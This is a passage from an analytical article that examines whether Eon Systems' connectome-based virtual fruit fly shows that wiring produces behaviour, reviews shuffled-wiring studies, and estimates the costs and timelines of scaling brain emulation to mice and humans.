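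Fly neurons are also less interchangeable than the first commenter assumed. The grooming circuit has only one aBN1 neuron on each side of the brain, so an error in how that cell behaves isn't averaged out across a group of similar cells. Small experiments could find such errors one at a time, but a fly's brain has thousands of cell types, and the largest test of the model covered 106.

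## Whether the fly's wiring produced the behaviour

The wiring produced the virtual fly's behaviour in Eon's video only if a brain with different wiring would have made the same body behave differently. Viewers can easily overlook this condition because the virtual fly behaves like a fly and its brain model copies a fly's wiring. Eon has not published a comparison with different wiring, but other researchers have since run several on similar models.

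### A script in place of a brain

In his Preserving Hope essay, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston proposed the simplest alternative brain, a script with three rules: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. Ready-made controllers carry out the movements, so he argued that the script would produce much the same video.

Wang-Chen and colleagues, who made the virtual body, had already built something close to this. In one of their demonstrations, the fly has to reach the source of an attractive smell while avoiding two unpleasant ones. A short formula compares the strength of each smell on the two sides of the head and turns the difference into a steering command. This gets the fly to the attractive source without any model of a brain.

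A script could have produced the same video, so the video is weak evidence that the fly's wiring produced the behaviour. The connectome may still have played a part. According to Eon Systems, signals from the virtual dust passed through the brain model before the fly groomed, so cutting the right connections should have stopped the grooming. It is unclear whether wiring unlike a fly's would also have produced it.

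### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a preprint called *The digital sphinx*. It describes a deliberately absurd animal, a simulated fruit fly that walks with the nervous system of a worm.

The worm is *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons and no legs. The team turned its connectome into a network whose settings stayed fixed during training. They trained only the ordinary artificial neural networks they added to connect it to the fly's body. These converted signals from the body into input for the worm's neurons, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs.

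The team trained them with deep reinforcement learning, using a tool described in *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) that rewards a simulated body for reproducing movements recorded from a real animal. After training, the fly's body walked realistically.

Brunton's team concluded that such a result shows almost nothing about how a brain produces walking. They argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the network that drives the legs. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, agreed. He told The Transmitter that the activity of even 300 neurons is random enough for training to map it to realistic leg movements. Brunton's team recommended building models from detailed biological data and testing their predictions in experiments.

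The preprint's reviewers supported the warning but found a gap in the argument. One asked the team to try a random network or a shuffled worm connectome, which it had not done. Two others noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a real rhythm that the trained network turned into steps. One of them also asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

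Eon had approached Brunton and Tuthill in early 2025 about collaborating, but no collaboration followed. They began the sphinx in December, before the video appeared, and hurried to finish the preprint afterwards.

### Whether Eon trained its fly in the same way

The sphinx counts most heavily against Eon's fly if Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body. The Transmitter reported that it did, but the primary sources suggest it did not.

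Eon Systems set the links by hand and mentioned reinforcement learning only as an alternative. Wang-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a separate demonstration, in which a fly had to walk around an obstacle to reach the source of a smell. The training taught a network where to turn, but the same ready-made controller still moved the legs.

Eon probably did not use reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body. It may have trained some of the movement controllers by imitation. The grooming controller is the most plausible candidate, because Eon took the walking controller from NeuroMechFly with only slight changes.

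Eon's few hand-set links cannot learn to compensate for an unsuitable brain, as the sphinx's trained networks could, which partly helps Eon's case. But Eon's controllers produce well-formed steps whatever brain sends the command, so the fly's walking is no better evidence that the wiring produced the behaviour. Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to this body might generate a walking fly.

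He is probably right about walking. The switch from walking to grooming would be harder for a random network to produce, because dust would have to activate the grooming neurons but not the feeding neurons, and sugar would have to do the opposite.

### Other virtual flies

In 2025, researchers at Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind published a virtual fly that uses no connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how they trained an artificial network on recordings of real flies until it could reproduce the flies' movements. The virtual fly walks and flies along complicated paths and steers its flight by sight, so it can do things that Eon's fly cannot.

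A Chinese team combined the two approaches in February 2026, a few weeks before Eon's video. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* describes a controller based on the fly connectome, in which signals can travel only between neurons that connect in the real brain. The team used reinforcement learning to train it to move a simulated body. Some readers thought this was a bigger achievement than Eon's, and the connectome-based network did control more of the movement. But the training makes it harder to tell how much the original wiring contributed.

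In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist programmer describes trying to rebuild Eon's demonstration on a laptop. The programmer joined Eon's published brain code to NeuroMechFly in about three days and produced five seconds of a fly shuffling forwards and turning slightly left.

The programmer had directly stimulated a neuron called P9, because Eon's code appeared to do the same, and this made the fly walk. The programmer at first thought it was walking towards sugar, but stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons did not drive it forward. If Eon also stimulated P9 directly for the video, that would explain why the fly walks when it tastes nothing, and the wiring would at most have slowed, turned or stopped a fly that Eon had already set walking. The evidence is indirect, because the published code does not include the link to the body, and in its technical account, Eon names a different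 neuron, oDN1, for forward speed.

The programmer's grooming test failed. Stimulating the antennae made the front legs flail, which one reader compared to breakdancing. The programmer suspected an error in how the code positioned the legs, which suggests that much of the graceful grooming in Eon's video depends on the controller.

| Virtual fly | Source of the brain's wiring | What people trained or set by hand |
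|---|---|---|
| Janelia and DeepMind | None | The whole controller, trained |
| Chinese team's graph model | Fly brain | A controller in the shape of the connectome, trained |
| Digital sphinx | Worm | Networks linking the worm's neurons to the fly's body, trained |
| Eon | Fly brain | Links between brain and body, set by hand |

### The male connectome and the video games

The male fly connectome, which Janelia and Google released in September 2026, includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacks. Modellers who use it no longer have to decide by hand that a certain neuron means "walk". Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on an earlier map of a female's brain and nerve cord, told The Transmitter that previous connectomes had been "kind of a brain in a vat".

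Within days, programmers were using the male map to play video games. On 6 September, Alex Wormuth connected it to *Doom*, a shooting game. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and software converts the resulting activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons of the PPL101 type. According to TechSpot, Wormuth wanted to see whether the network could learn to survive. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* said the signal both rewards survival and punishes mistakes, but Wormuth mentioned only damage.

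A day later, Jessica Paquette posted a video of the connectome playing *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario jumps around and keeps walking into walls. Gizmodo reported that another developer wrote about running all 166,700 neurons inside *Minecraft*. Someone else made a fly play *Beat Saber*, a game where players slice blocks in time to music.

Mineault found that most of these projects lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. He gave the example of the *Beat Saber* fly, whose developer acknowledged that it could play only the one song it had learned. The fly made little use of what it saw, so it had probably memorised the moves. Other developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself during training. Mineault found this "cool" but thought the connectome was "beside the point". He was pleased that the public was playing with real scientific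 data, but considered a working loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

The games have the same weakness as the sphinx. If a program can learn to turn almost any activity into the right button presses, a good score is no evidence that the fly's wiring matters. Flies also didn't evolve to play *Doom*, so a bad score isn't evidence that the wiring doesn't matter.

### An untrained brain and nerve cord

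The best evidence that the wiring matters comes from a model with no trained parts. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the female map. They used the same neuron equations and settings as the 2024 brain model behind Eon's fly.

They also made shuffled copies of the wiring, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory sign but had different partners. Strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made the feeding neuron MN9 fire about twice a second with the real wiring, but never with the shuffled wiring. This is close to the comparison needed for Eon's feeding scene, though it uses a map of a different fly.

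The team tested 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour. Seven met the criteria the team had written down in advance, and no longer met them when the team shuffled the wiring. Some of the others failed because the map omits something, such as the electrical connections through which an escape neuron drives a jumping muscle. The sugar result fell below the passing threshold when the team gave every neuron a little background activity.

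The team then connected the network to NeuroMechFly and released 20 virtual flies in each of nine arenas. The arenas held 32 odour sources in total, many behind walls.

| Brain | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 (18%) |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.45 (11%) |
| None: a random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

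To test whether the flies were using their senses, the team also replayed each fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, ignoring any new signals from the brain. The flies reached 2% of the sources in these replays, compared with 94% when they started from the same position with their senses working.

These large differences are weaker evidence about steering than they appear, because Minnick and colleagues wrote the rule that compares the odour on the fly's left and right and works out the turn. The network supplies a single number, based on the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons, that determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the smell and how strongly. This number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring.

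When the team fixed that number at 1.44 in a smaller arena with three sources, the flies with shuffled brains reached 2.55 sources on average, up from 0.10. Flies without a mushroom body reached all three. A one-line script that makes the fly approach a given smell could therefore replace the wiring's main contribution to the task.

The shuffle was also drastic. In the run where the team recorded every neuron, 77% of the mushroom body's neurons were active with the real wiring, compared with 2% with the shuffled wiring. The experiment shows that the real wiring carries smell signals to the mushroom body and the shuffled wiring mostly does not. To find out whether the detailed pattern of connections inside the mushroom body matters, the team would have to shuffle only those connections.

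Two other results are harder to reproduce with a script. With all the steering rules switched off, stimulating the neuron DNa01 on either side turned the fly towards that side. With shuffled wiring, the fly turned left whichever side was stimulated. Stimulating DNa02, the other steering neuron that Eon used, did not reliably turn the fly towards the stimulated side.

The other result involves learning. The team let certain synapses in the mushroom body weaken when the fly smelled an odour and received a simulated dopamine signal, much as they do in living flies. All 20 flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But in the unadjusted network the dopamine signal had the same effect without the odour, because most of the cells that should respond to smells were active all the time. The fly learned about the odour itself only after the team reduced one class of synapse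 to 15% of its original strength.

### Rhythm without coordination

Much of the walking that makes a fly look alive requires no special wiring. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), Guan, Zhao and colleagues simulated the leg circuits of two male nerve cords, each with about 10,000 neurons. They switched on the two neurons that start forward walking and watched the motor neurons. They compared the real wiring with rewired versions, and ran the same search for good settings on both so that the comparison did not favour the real wiring.

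Many rewired networks produced rhythms at least as regular as those of the real networks. But walking also requires opposing muscles to alternate, one relaxing while the other pulls. The team scored this from 1, for perfect alternation, to −1, for muscles pulling together. The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17. No rewired version of the first scored above 0.15, and no rewired version of the second scored above 0.08.

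The real wiring does better because neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons tend to inhibit those of the opposing muscle, usually through another cell. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the rhythm continued but the alternation disappeared.

The result has limits. The advantage was largest at the joint where the leg meets the body, and it was smaller in the second nerve cord. The simulations had no body or sensory feedback and assumed that glutamate inhibits neurons. Still, Guan and colleagues sensibly suggest that researchers should test wiring on coordination instead of rhythm. The sphinx's reviewers had wondered whether the worm supplied a real rhythm, but in these simulations even scrambled networks produced one. In Eon's fly, the controller coordinates the legs, so the video doesn't test the fly's wiring on the part of walking where it mattered most in these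 simulations.

### When shuffled wiring does as well

Real wiring does not always perform best. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports simulations of the fly's internal compass that tested whether a network could hold a direction steady. The real wiring drifted by 1.7 degrees and did better than 29 of 30 random networks. But it did better than only 24 of 30 networks that kept each neuron's number of connections, which was not enough to establish an advantage. On a second task, keeping track of turns, all 30 of those networks did better than the real wiring.

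The choice of random network therefore matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds in a study of the fly's visual system. The first joins neurons at random and keeps only the total number of connections. The second swaps the targets of two connections, so that A to B and C to D become A to D and C to B, and every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. The paper reports that the apparent advantages of real wiring in trained networks largely disappeared when it was compared with the second kind.

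Some of a brain's behaviour may therefore depend on how many connections each neuron has, not on which neurons it connects to. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports similar results from experiments on a fly larva's connectome. The coarse statistics of the wiring were enough to reproduce the network's overall response, but the exact wiring affected where particular inputs went.

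A shuffled network may also outperform the real wiring simply because shuffling gave it a shortcut from the senses to movement. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) simulated the evolution of virtual animals that search for food. Two common ways of shuffling sent more than 10% of the smell system's output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. When Park gave the real wiring the same shortcut, the animals became much better at finding food.

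Whether the real wiring outperforms shuffled wiring can also depend on properties of neurons that the map does not record. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) describes a model of smell learning in which the real wiring did better when all types of a certain neuron were equally excitable. When each type's activity matched measurements from living flies, the real wiring learned in 1 of 120 settings, while two kinds of shuffled wiring learned in 34% and 28%. The study treats this as a fault in the model rather than in the fly. Eon's brain model also gives every neuron the same properties, so if the real wiring did better there, the result would need checking with other assumptions about those properties.

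### Tests that would settle it for Eon's fly

Eon could run the most basic test with what it already has, by keeping the body, the arena and the links between them, and replacing the brain with several kinds of shuffled network. Eon should adjust each shuffled brain's links as carefully as it did the real brain's, or the real brain would have an advantage unrelated to its wiring. If most of the shuffled flies also groomed when dusty and ate when they found sugar, the particular wiring would not explain those behaviours.

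Silencing neurons would test the explanation in more detail. In the 2024 brain model, the JO-F touch neurons activate the grooming circuit only if three inhibitory neurons are silent. If the same holds in Eon's fly, stimulating JO-F alone should leave it walking, and also silencing those three neurons should make it groom. This prediction would not follow from a script with a rule for dust, because a script has no neurons to silence. The test also needs a comparison with random damage. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, their fly reached none of three odour sources, but it still reached an average of 2.55 when they removed the same number of neurons at random.

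Testing the virtual fly in new situations would show whether it can do more than Eon planned for. Eon could first write down what it predicts from the wiring, then mix a bitter taste into the sugar or let dust fall while the fly is eating. A script would need a new rule for each case. Biologists could then put living flies in the same situations to check the predictions.

The hardest test is whether a copy keeps what one particular fly learned, which Eon's online critic proposed as a test for an upload. Researchers could train ten flies, tossing a coin for each to decide which of two smells it should learn to avoid, and then scan their brains. A separate team that did not know the results of the tosses would build the copies and see which smell each one avoided. The chance that all ten would match their originals by luck is 1 in 1,024.

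Current models would probably fail to preserve a learned habit such as avoiding a smell, because they estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. When Minnick and colleagues trained their virtual fly, the average strength of the connections involved fell from 0.513 to 0.138 millivolts while the number of synapses stayed the same. If living flies store the habit in a similar way, a model built from synapse counts would give those connections their untrained strength, and the copy would move straight towards the smell that the original had learned to avoid. To preserve the habit, researchers would need to estimate each synapse's strength from another feature in the scan, such as its size or shape.

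## Whether going from a fly to a human is only a matter of scale

Even a virtual fly that kept the original fly's habits would be a long way from a virtual mouse or person. Wissner-Gross thinks the difference is mostly one of size. He wrote, in a passage that Clark copied to a mailing list, that if a fly brain can close the loop from sensing to movement in simulation, "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind".

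Going from a fly to a human is a matter of scale only if Eon has successfully emulated the fly's brain, its method also works in mammals, and the remaining costs are mainly for scanning and computing.

### What closing the loop shows

Eon did close a loop, as Wissner-Gross claimed in the excerpt on Human Progress, but the claim about the mouse also requires the brain model inside the loop to be a good copy of a fly's brain. A thermostat closes a loop too when it turns on the heating, which warms the room and changes the thermostat's reading.

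Eon Systems did not claim in its technical account that going from a fly to a human is only a matter of scale. The team expected to need learning and measurements of working neurons, which a bigger wiring map would not supply.

Wissner-Gross was also more modest in his TBPN interview, where, according to TBPN Digest, he compared the fly to "level one or level two" of self-driving cars. At those levels, the car helps with steering or speed but a person still has to drive. That comparison suits the fly better than "scale, not kind" because the levels describe how much a car can do without help, whatever its size.

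Carboncopies judges the whole field more harshly. It says nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

### The worm that was mapped first

If size were the main obstacle, researchers would probably have emulated the roundworm *C. elegans* long ago. It has about 300 neurons, 0.2% as many as a fly's brain. Its first wiring map came out in 1986, after researchers spent 15 years tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. They have since mapped about ten more worms.

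Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts to use the map to simulate a working worm. A Japanese-led project in 2005 simulated the worm's movement but had to use machine learning to fill in unmeasured values. OpenWorm, an open collaboration launched in 2011, built detailed models of the worm's cells and body. Its virtual worm can crawl, but in the published version signals ran only from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback.

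BAAIWorm, a virtual worm, had a working loop between brain, body and surroundings in 2024, two years before Eon's fly did. It models 136 neurons in detail and a soft body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical. But it covers fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and one main behaviour.

A 2023 experiment helps explain why the wiring map has not been enough. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms while recording from other neurons in the head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not travel as the map predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and none of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

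The worm may be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Most of its neurons use smoothly varying signals instead of pulses, so a simple model of firing fits them badly. Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the worm is also difficult to record from. A crawling worm swings its head from side to side by nearly twice the head's width every second. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely.

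Even some sceptics of uploading are therefore careful with the worm example. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* is one sceptical piece, and its author told a commenter that the worm's failure was "less of a slam dunk" against human uploads than the commenter thought.

That caution is fair, but it does not support Wissner-Gross's position. If an animal with 300 neurons can be harder to emulate than one with 139,255, the difficulty depends on the animal's biology and the available tools as well as its size.

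Another project shows how much data even a worm might require. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about the next 20 seconds of brain activity. The networks improved steadily with more data. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Finding the rules that neurons follow

Besides a wiring map, an emulation needs the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. Finding those rules is called functionalization. It gets harder as the timescale gets longer.

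| Timescale | What happens in a living brain | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Inputs raise or lower a neuron's voltage until it fires | Included, with one rule for every neuron |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use | Missing |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in synapses store memories, and hormones alter how neurons respond | Missing |
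| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear, which changes the wiring itself | Missing |

Biologists know most about the first row. They can put an electrode in a neuron, send it a signal and watch the response as often as they like, and they have had good equations for that response since the 1950s.

To learn how a synapse changes over a day, a researcher has to examine it at the beginning and end of the day. An electron microscope can show its structure in detail, but only once, because the animal has to be dead. Recordings from living animals last longer but cover far less. One team filmed a fly's brain for 30 seconds every five minutes for a week, producing more than 15 hours of data, but from only a small number of neurons.

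Mistakes at the longer timescales would be easy to miss at first. Benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, can stop people from forming new memories even while they can still hold a conversation. These drugs change how brain cells respond but leave the wiring in place. An emulation with the wrong rules for learning might likewise seem normal for several minutes and then drift away from the original.

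Wissner-Gross reasonably replies that neurons of the same type probably follow much the same rules in every mouse, so researchers may need to find them only once per species. After that, each new brain would need only a scan, and the problem would be mostly one of scale.

Eon says it is working on the gap between structure and function. On its *Upload the Human* page, it called this gap "the hardest open question in neuroscience" and claimed that its software predicts how neurons fire from anatomy alone with 70% accuracy. It described the rest as "a data problem, not a science problem", but did not explain there what the 70% measures or which animal it comes from. Five months earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, had called inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge.

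People also dispute whether copying a brain requires understanding it. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes the view that it does not, and tentatively attributes that view to Robin Hanson, one of Eon's advisers. The post's author, who doubts it, spends whole days on questions such as why certain neurons in a mouse's hearing centre have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. Hanson's side could be right that copying a brain doesn't require knowing why the receptors are there, but it would still require detecting them and measuring what they do to the cell.

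### What changes in a mammal

Eon's method relies on single neurons that biologists can find in every fly and whose effects they have already tested, such as MN9 for feeding and DNa02 for steering. Researchers know few mouse neurons individually, and mouse movements usually depend on large groups of cells, so Eon's team could not steer a virtual mouse by reading a handful of them.

Checking the model would also be much harder. The largest recordings from mice cover about a million neurons twice a second, or two million measurements per second. To record all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is fast enough to follow most firing, researchers would need

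```
70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements per second
```

which is 7,000 times as many. A human brain would need 17.2 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, another 7,000-fold increase would take about 33 years.

The pace may not last, because brain tissue scatters light and electrodes damage the cells they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain "extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". They propose instead that researchers learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then use that relationship to fill in what they cannot record in a mouse or a person.

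In that plan, the fly is useful for practice, but nobody yet knows how well rules learned from insects carry over to mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues list the fly's evolutionary distance from mammals as a drawback. The young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a brain built more like ours than the fly's is, and Schons expects the first good emulation to be of a zebrafish.

Human brains are also harder to study than those of lab animals. Scientists can breed mice whose neurons glow when active or switch off under a light, but they cannot do this with people. They record from single human neurons only in patients who already need brain surgery or implants, and only in tiny areas.

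### Why frozen connections matter more in a mouse

An adult fly can walk, groom and feed soon after it emerges from its pupa, without having to learn how. This is why a model with fixed connections can reproduce parts of these behaviours from the wiring.

Mice also groom without being taught, but they have to learn where their food is, which other mice to avoid and how to get around their territory. If a frozen model walked and groomed like a mouse, it would pass a test of what mice inherit, but we would learn little about whether it could reproduce what they learn.

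In a project involving 11 laboratories, researchers trained mice to turn a small wheel according to where a striped pattern appeared on a screen. A frozen copy of one of those mice might be able to do the task if the scan captured the strengths of its synapses. If the researchers then reversed the rule, the frozen copy, unlike a living mouse, could not learn the new one. There would be no reason to expect a generic mouse model, built by combining data from many animals, to do the task.

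The problem is worse for people, who learn their language, their skills and who their friends are. A frozen copy of a person could perhaps hold a short conversation, but it would forget the beginning once that faded from short-term memory, because it could not form new lasting memories.

### The multiplication from fly to human

The claim that the difference is one of "scale, not kind" holds up best for scanning. Slicing, imaging and tracing are broadly the same for any brain, and because the brain is dead, the imaging can be done slowly. But the increases in scale are very large.

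| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Increase in neurons | | 500 times | 1,200 times |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | About 440 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Increase in volume | | 11,000 times | 2,700 times |
| Raw images at 10-nanometre resolution | 80 terabytes | About 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

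Brain volume grows faster than the number of neurons because mammals' neurons are bigger and have longer branches. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and each takes up about 22 times as much space, so its volume is about 11,000 times as large.

Recent projects on small animals have paid roughly $100 to map each neuron, down from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for about $1 billion would require a price of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

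Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). At the same resolution, a mouse brain would require about 230 billion images.

Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated how long one electron microscope would take to image a whole brain. The fastest system they considered should image 0.3 mm³ a month. They put the mouse brain at 500 mm³, slightly more than in the table above, which gives:

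```
Fly:        0.04 mm³ ÷ 0.3 = 0.13 months, or about 4 days
Mouse:       500 mm³ ÷ 0.3 = 1,667 months, or about 139 years
Human: 1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 0.3 = 4 million months, or about 333,000 years
```

These figures assume that the microscope runs continuously. Its builders expected it to run 65% of the time, which would raise the mouse figure to more than 200 years.

At $500,000 each, 200 microscopes would cost $100 million. Running in parallel without a break, they could image a mouse brain in about eight months, but they would need nearly 1,700 years to image a human brain. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 33,000 microscopes, costing around $17 billion.

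A separate estimate for the mouse leads to a similar result. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, by Collins and colleagues' figure for the mouse brain's volume, so imaging it at the same rate would take 240,000 microscope-years. If the mouse brain took four years instead of five, the human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years.

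### Cheaper ways to scan

Until recently, correcting the software's mistakes would have cost even more than imaging. Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million years of full-time work, compared with 33 years for the fly.

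Google's new PATHFINDER software, which learned what real neurons look like from thousands of human-checked examples, reduces proofreading about 80-fold. A mouse brain would still take 35 million hours to proofread.

E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each neuron a combination of protein tags that show up as colours under a microscope. Each tag is either present or absent, so every extra tag doubles the number of combinations, and 18 tags give 2¹⁸, or 262,144. Giving every mouse neuron its own combination would take at least 27 tags, and doing the same for human neurons would take at least 37, only ten more.

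In practice it would take more tags than that, because neurons get their combinations at random and some would get the same one. The bigger obstacle in humans is that living neurons have to make the tags themselves. Researchers can arrange that in a laboratory mouse, but it would be much harder to justify in a person.

These colours can be seen with a light microscope, which is faster and cheaper than an electron microscope but normally too blurry to show synapses. Expansion microscopy gets round this by soaking the tissue in a gel that swells and can enlarge it about 20 times in each direction. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, such as receptors, that electron microscope images do not show. But Collins and colleagues point out that a human brain enlarged 24 times could be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up first, and damage at the cuts could break the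 connections they wanted to trace.

Schons thinks that with these advances, a full map of a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million. Extrapolating roughly to a human brain, he estimates about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one.

Mapping a mammal's brain is therefore expensive but probably possible. Because a human brain is so much larger, nobody plans to map it the way FlyWire mapped the fly's, with people correcting each neuron.

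### Whether computing is the obstacle

A lack of computing power does not explain why no one has yet simulated the worm faithfully. Schons writes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. He estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20 modern graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000.

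Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but it cannot be a copy of one because its connections are guesses. In 2024 they ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, simulating about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed. They had no wiring map, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

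On the 2025 report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that data is the bottleneck, "not hardware or algorithms". They mean both wiring maps and experimental data on how neurons behave, so the remaining costs go well beyond scanning and computing.

### Eon's plan for a mouse

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, The Decoder reported in March 2026. That would mean finishing by about March 2028.

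In *Upload the Human*, Eon said it had scanned 1.35 mm³ of mouse brain. On another version of its homepage, presumably a later one, it gave a figure of 1.81 mm³ and called this 47% of all the neural tissue ever scanned. If so, the worldwide total was about 3.9 mm³, less than 1% of a mouse brain.

Both versions give Eon's scanning speed as one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, a mouse brain of 440 mm³ would take about 37 years to scan. To finish in two years, Eon would have to average 18 mm³ a month, and that would leave no time for building or testing the emulation.

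Eon says its scanning is accelerating and its microscopes cost a hundredth as much as existing ones, so it could speed up by building more. An 18-fold increase is ambitious but possible for a company with enough money. Eon's plan for humans is much less plausible. The company promises the first human uploads in the second year, at four months per person. Scanning a brain of 1.2 million mm³ in four months would require 300,000 mm³ a month, 300,000 times Eon's stated speed.

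Money is another obstacle. Eon's $3.5 million seed round is far less than the $100 million Schons thinks a mouse map would cost, although the company was raising more in March. As of early December 2026, Eon was not known to have announced a mouse connectome or emulation.

### Comparing the forecasts

| Goal | Who | Forecast date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons | Zanichelli and colleagues | Potentially within the decade | Low hundreds of millions of dollars |
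| The same | Schons | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million |
| Mouse wiring map | McGovern Institute | Another 10 to 15 years | Not given |
| Mouse emulation | Eon | By about March 2028 | Not given |
| The same | Schons | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human emulation | Schons | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Moving human minds to the cloud | Wissner-Gross | 2031 to 2036 | Not given |

Schons calls his dates optimistic. His mouse and human dates assume that someone first succeeds with a smaller brain, and he says the costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would push human emulation to the end of the century.

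Eon's date for the mouse is earlier than Schons's earliest date for a well-tested fly. It is also well before researchers expect to have even a wiring map of the mouse brain, which the McGovern Institute estimates is 10 to 15 years away. The US National Institutes of Health funds a separate mapping effort that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

The company's schedule also does not fit well with the report that Shiu helped write. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend demonstrating validated emulations in small animals first, partly to justify the large investments that mammals would require. Shiu may not agree with everything in a report with five authors, but the fly Eon released five months later was not a validated emulation, and the company was already presenting the mouse as the next step.

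Much of the disagreement over dates comes from different expectations of AI. Wissner-Gross told TBPN that AI systems are already improving themselves, so he presumably expects them to speed up neuroscience. Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps, as it already has with tracing neurons. He doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, because many of them involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. AI could also design better experiments or find patterns that let researchers skip some of them, so Schons's dates may prove too late. But an AI system that worked out the rules of learning would still have to check them against living brains, which could take weeks because some changes in a mouse's brain happen that slowly.

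Wissner-Gross and Schons are also forecasting different things. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals to get enough. His dates don't cover copying a particular person's memories and personality, which he considers even more speculative. Wissner-Gross expects people to be able to move their own minds to the cloud, which is harder, and he expects it at least a decade before Schons expects generic emulations.

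## Brain emulation as a route to general AI

A general AI is a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Human brains already do that work, so a computer running a good enough copy of one would be a general AI, even if nobody could explain how it thought. Studying brains could also be useful without a complete copy, because researchers who worked out how parts of a brain learn or plan could use the same methods in ordinary AI software.

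### Copying a brain without understanding it

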